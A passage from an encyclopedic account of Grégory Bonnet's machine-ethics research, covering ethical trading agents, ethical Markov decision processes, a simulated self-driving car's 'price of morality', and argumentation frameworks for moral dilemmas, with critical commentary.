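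The simulation confirms that the program applies its rules, but the outcome for EDF was certain from the start, because all three principles exclude immoral trades. Oddly, the agent must also keep the EDF shares it starts with, because selling them counts as trading, whereas an investor who objects to nuclear power would probably want to sell them. The experiment did not establish how much profit the agent loses by acting ethically, or how a larger population of ethical agents would affect the market.

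In their 2017 work on cooperation, Cointe and colleagues added judgments of other agents. They used a market with six assets, where agents had various ethics or none and all information was available to everyone. The agents' images of one another settled at values consistent with the ethics the researchers had given them. This is a useful check on the method, although real traders can hide what they do.

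### What the model leaves open

The model's main advantage is that people can inspect it. Cointe and colleagues left out emotions so that anyone can trace a decision back to explicit values, rules and principles. Because these are separate, a programmer can also replace Robin's moral rules without changing his principles.

But how well a principle works depends on how it is translated into a program. In 2016, Cointe and colleagues used an old objection to Kant, in which a killer asks where his intended victim is hiding and threatens the person who knows. In their table, telling the killer the truth satisfies the doctrine of double effect, while lying does not. They give no reasons, and it is hard to see why escaping a threat would justify giving up the victim if the person can also refuse to answer. The agent does refuse in the end, because of another principle. The example in the 2017 journal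 version no longer includes double effect.

The image is also somewhat at odds with the white paper's warning about numbers, since its weights and its thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 have no objective basis. But the numbers only summarise judgments that the agent has already reached by reasoning, and the agent does not use them to weigh one value against another.

Cointe and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The model has no degrees of desire or rightness, so it cannot express how far an action falls short. It covers only immediate actions, assumes that all agents share the same vocabulary of values, and does not address how an agent would learn another's moral rules. Speed is also a problem, especially in finance. According to ETHICAA, high-frequency traders decide within about a millisecond, and automated reasoning takes far longer. One remedy in the white paper is to apply the principles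 one at a time, in order of preference, and choose at random among the remaining actions when time runs out.

In *Un modèle éthique pour les MDP multi-agents*, Stojanovski places the 2016 model among those based on logic and argumentation. He considers these models strong on values and moral theories but weak on sequences of decisions under uncertainty. For instance, Robin can judge a gift but not a plan that may fail partway through.

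Boissier later worked with Rémy Chaput and colleagues on agents that learn how to act in a changing environment. In *Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique* (2021), learning agents try out actions, and judging agents use explicit rules to evaluate the results. Several judges can assess the same learner from different points of view, and non-experts can understand the judges more easily than the learner. In tests on energy distribution in a simulated smart grid, the learners came to comply with the judges' rules, even when those rules changed. However, only the judges have explicit ethical rules, so a learner, unlike Robin, cannot justify its choice by pointing to a rule.

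## Professor and team leader: recent models, posts and stated views (2018 to 2026)

In 2018, the year ETHICAA ended, Bonnet obtained his habilitation, which qualified him to direct doctoral research. According to the bibliography *Grégory Bonnet*, it dealt with the reliability, honesty and ethics of systems of autonomous agents.

GREYC's *Organigramme du Groupe de Recherche en Informatique Image et Instrumentation de Caen* (2024), the laboratory's staff chart for January of that year, still lists Bonnet as a maître de conférences. He appears as a professor in GREYC's *Organigramme* (2025), dated 26 September. Both charts show him as leader of the MAD team and as responsible for careers in the laboratory. He also co-led a working group on computational aspects of ethics in 2023 and was secretary of AFIA, the French association for artificial intelligence, in 2025.

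The team had ten permanent members in 2025, including Bonnet. GREYC divides the team's research into reasoning, agents and decisions under uncertainty, and lists Mihail Stojanovski among its doctoral students without naming his supervisor. Bonnet has continued to study coalitions, publishing papers in 2021 and 2023 on groups that agents form repeatedly without knowing what they will gain. The bibliography lists at least 57 papers by him up to 2024, and none from 2025 or 2026.

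### A simulation of ethics

In a talk in June 2023, Bonnet argued that programming an agent to be ethical does not make it ethical. In his view, the program only simulates ethics, as other programs simulate emotions, and a human observer must judge whether its decisions are ethically sound. When Robin's program classes a gift as right, for instance, it has applied its rules correctly, but a person may still disagree. Bonnet added that people making such judgments must stay alert to their own subjectivity.

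The observer may be an unreliable judge. In 2019, Bonnet cited experiments by the psychologist Bertram Malle on whether an agent's shape changes how people judge its decisions. If it does, people could judge the same program to be ethical in one body but not in another.

In 2023 Bonnet repeated ETHICAA's advice to make models readable and modular, since people can only judge what they can understand. He went further than ETHICAA by recommending an emphasis on qualitative models over quantitative ones.

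In 2019 he also raised practical concerns about medicine. He asked whether patients could still choose another treatment, and whether physicians could go against the program, if a program is good at choosing treatments. He added that a result from a group of people may not apply to an individual patient. With robots, he warned about manipulation, since people tend to trust a robot more if it expresses emotions. He took no position on language models or catastrophic AI risk in either talk.

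### How he compares the approaches

In 2023 Bonnet compared the main ways of programming ethics:

| Approach | Merits | Drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning principles from example cases | General; makes some principles explicit | Omits concepts such as responsibility; does not evaluate policies; has the usual limits of machine learning |
| Deep learning from people's moral judgments | General; takes account of context; can draw on several collections of cases | No explicit ethical concepts; correlations instead of reasoning; the cases do not cover sequences of decisions |
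| Decision theory | General; comes with mathematical proofs | Some constraints are hard to express; causality is only implicit; no distinction between morality and ethics |
| Argumentation | Non-experts can understand it; many extensions exist | No logic behind the arguments; no ethical principles to structure the attacks between them |
| Declarative models, which state rules in logic | General; fairly easy to read; decisions come with proofs | Heavy computation; difficulty expressing uncertainty |

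The judgment model he developed with Cointe and Boissier is declarative.

Researchers who favour learning can reasonably reply that explicit rules cover only what their writers foresaw, and that someone has to rewrite them when circumstances or a community's norms change. Robin's program links gifts to generosity only because a programmer wrote that link into it. Bonnet's example of deep learning draws on people's judgments of 32,000 real-life anecdotes. Its creators, Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi, argue that a system must be able to anticipate the norms of the different communities in which it operates.

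Bonnet's complaint that deep learning offers correlations instead of reasoning is also less convincing now that models write out their reasoning before they answer. His objection about explicit concepts remains more convincing, because a written explanation does not prove that the model's decision was based on those reasons.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) combines the two. It proposes an agent that learns from rewards (reinforcement learning) but works out its moral obligations from explicit reasons. The design is modular, as Bonnet recommends.

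Declarative models have meanwhile made some progress with uncertainty. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) presents a logic for evaluating what an agent chooses to say when it is unsure of the facts. In this logic, a set of beliefs and a decision together determine all the consequences, so the uncertainty lies in the agent's knowledge. In many tasks, though, the outcome of an action depends on chance, and Bonnet and his colleagues turned to decision theory for these.

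### Ethical Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function T that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Each transition has a reward. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

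Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, replace this reward with moral values. Their co-authors are Bonnet and Abdel-Illah Mouaddib, and all four work at GREYC. An ethical MDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, C, E, R⟩, with three new elements:

- The ethical context C marks each value as positive (1), negative (−1) or neutral (0) for the agent. Obedience, for example, may be positive for one agent and negative for another.
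- The moral worth E gives each transition a score for every value: 1 if the transition promotes the value, −1 if it demotes it, and 0 if the value is irrelevant.
- The ethical reward R consists of four counts. Promoting a negative value causes harm (H), and demoting it repairs harm (H′). Promoting a positive value causes good (G), and demoting it undoes good (G′).

The agent adds up the expected counts for each policy. It first looks for the policies with the lowest value of

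H − H′ + εH′, where 0 < ε < 1

and among these it chooses those with the highest value of

G − G′ − ε′G′, where 0 < ε′ < 1.

Because avoiding harm takes priority, the agent will not accept a worse harm score to achieve a greater good. The term εH′ ensures that repairing a harm never fully makes up for causing it.

Stojanovski and colleagues illustrate this with three policies of three steps each. With ε = 0.1, and all steps counting equally, the harm scores are as follows:

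| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Harm score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Blue wins, and red comes last even though it does the most good. Without ε, blue and green would tie.

The model addresses one of Bonnet's objections to decision theory because it separates morality (the values attached to transitions) from ethics (the order in which the agent deals with harm and good). It fits less well with his preference for qualitative models. With ε = 0.1, a policy that causes two harms and repairs both scores 0.2, so it ranks above a policy that causes one harm and doesn't repair it. A designer who thinks this ranking is wrong would have to adjust ε, and there is no obvious basis for choosing its value.

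How the designer words a value also matters. If honesty is listed as a positive value, a lie undoes good, and the agent considers it only in the second step. If dishonesty is listed as a negative value, the same lie causes harm, and the agent considers it in the first step.

### Testing the model on a simulated car

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2023), in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques*, had already tested a longer version of the model on a simulated self-driving car. Once the car had minimised harm and then maximised good, it chose the best remaining way to reach its destination. They expressed three kinds of ethics in the model: forbidden states, duties to take certain actions in certain states, and examples of good or bad behaviour to follow or avoid. They then measured the "price of morality", the percentage of value the car loses on its task compared with a car that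 has no ethics. Some of the results for three journeys of increasing difficulty were:

| Rule | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never drive at high speed | 26% | 26% | 34% |
| Never drive at normal or high speed where there are many pedestrians | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both bans together | 36% | 37% | 44% |
| Duty to drive slowly where there are many pedestrians | 15% | 16% | 22% |

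The zeros are odd because the ban in the second row, as described, requires the same slow driving as the duty in the last row, so the two rows should have similar figures. Stojanovski and colleagues explain that the ban allows the best policy of a car without ethics. But that policy evidently breaks the duty. The figures would make sense if the program had banned only normal speed, because the car could then comply by driving fast.

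The scenario comes from Justin Svegliato and colleagues, whose method searches for the best way to do the task within an ethical constraint. Each new ethical principle needs its own constraint, and if constraints conflict there may be no acceptable policy. Stojanovski and colleagues found similar trends in the price of morality, but their model can express all three kinds of ethics with the same elements. It also always produces a policy, because it minimizes harm rather than requiring that there be none.

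### Planning with several moral theories

In an ethical MDP, all values count equally. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues note in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (AAMAS 2025) that Stojanovski and colleagues left a ranking of values for future work. In Kolker and colleagues' method, the people who must approve a system rank several moral theories, such as utilitarianism and an ethics of duties, with ties where they are unsure.

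Their main example is an old dilemma about a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60 percent chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so his chance of surviving is 16 percent. If he steals, there is a 60 percent chance that both live, a 15 percent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 percent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 percent chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting, so a utilitarian would steal.

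An ethical MDP could give the opposite answer. Suppose a designer lists theft, Hal's death and Carla's death as three negative values. Waiting then has an expected harm of 0.84. Stealing has an expected harm of 1.5, with 1 for the theft and 0.25 for each possible death. Hal should therefore wait, because the theft counts as much as a certain death. The designer could make a death count for more by adding other values that it violates, but this would be an indirect way of assigning weights.

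Kolker and colleagues also object to judging a risky decision only by its expected value. They consider how each decision would look in hindsight, given what the agent knew at the time. A company that develops a beauty product may regret missing the chance to research a drug that could have saved lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it has no such regret, because it knowingly accepted the risk. Their method chooses the plan least likely to end in such regret. The drawback is a more complicated model, in which each theory needs its own description of what matters morally.

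### Arguments and one-way attacks

Kolker and colleagues represent these regrets as attacks between arguments. Bonnet had objected that argumentation had no logic behind the arguments, and he and Leturc had been working on a remedy. *Using n-ary multi-modal logics in argumentation frameworks to reason about ethics* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2024) constructs the arguments in a modal logic, the type of logic they had used for sincerity and manipulation.

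An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that follows from them. In standard logic-based argumentation, one argument attacks another by contradicting its conclusion or its premises. But moral considerations can conflict without contradicting each other. For example, it may be true that driving saves time and that not driving is better for the environment, even though nobody can act on both. Leturc and Bonnet therefore let the designer specify which parts of two statements must clash, or match, for one to attack the other.

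An earlier French version, published in the 2022 proceedings of the French AI conference JIAF (*Journées d'Intelligence Artificielle Fondamentale*), gives the example of a traveller who can drive, cycle, walk or take public transport. There is a health crisis, the roads are clear, and the traveller has a car. Cycling would be best for health, but the traveller has no bicycle, which defeats that argument. Driving would save time in an emergency, but there is none, and driving is bad for the environment. The authorities advise against public transport during a health crisis. The traveller should therefore walk.

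The result also depends on how Leturc and Bonnet rank the values, with health first, then the authorities' advice, the environment and finally saving time. Many people would find it hard to accept that the environmental argument would outweigh the argument for driving even in an emergency.

The new attacks also differ from standard ones, which Leturc and Bonnet show are "quasi-symmetric", meaning that any argument that attacks another is itself open to attack. If argument A concludes that B's premises are false, someone can use those premises to construct an argument that A's conclusion is false. Each side of a dilemma can then answer the other, and logic alone does not settle which should win.

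Their 2022 paper uses an example about lying to show how a one-way attack can help. One argument is that lying is always wrong, and another is that a person must lie when a life is in danger. These two attack each other. A third argument, that no life is in danger, attacks the argument for lying because the condition for that duty does not hold. The argument for lying cannot attack it in return, since a duty to lie in case of danger is not evidence of danger. The argument for lying is therefore defeated, and the person should tell the truth.

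This settles only dilemmas that depend on a fact. If a life really is in danger, the third argument is unavailable and the other two are deadlocked again, so the agent needs a ranking of values to choose between them.
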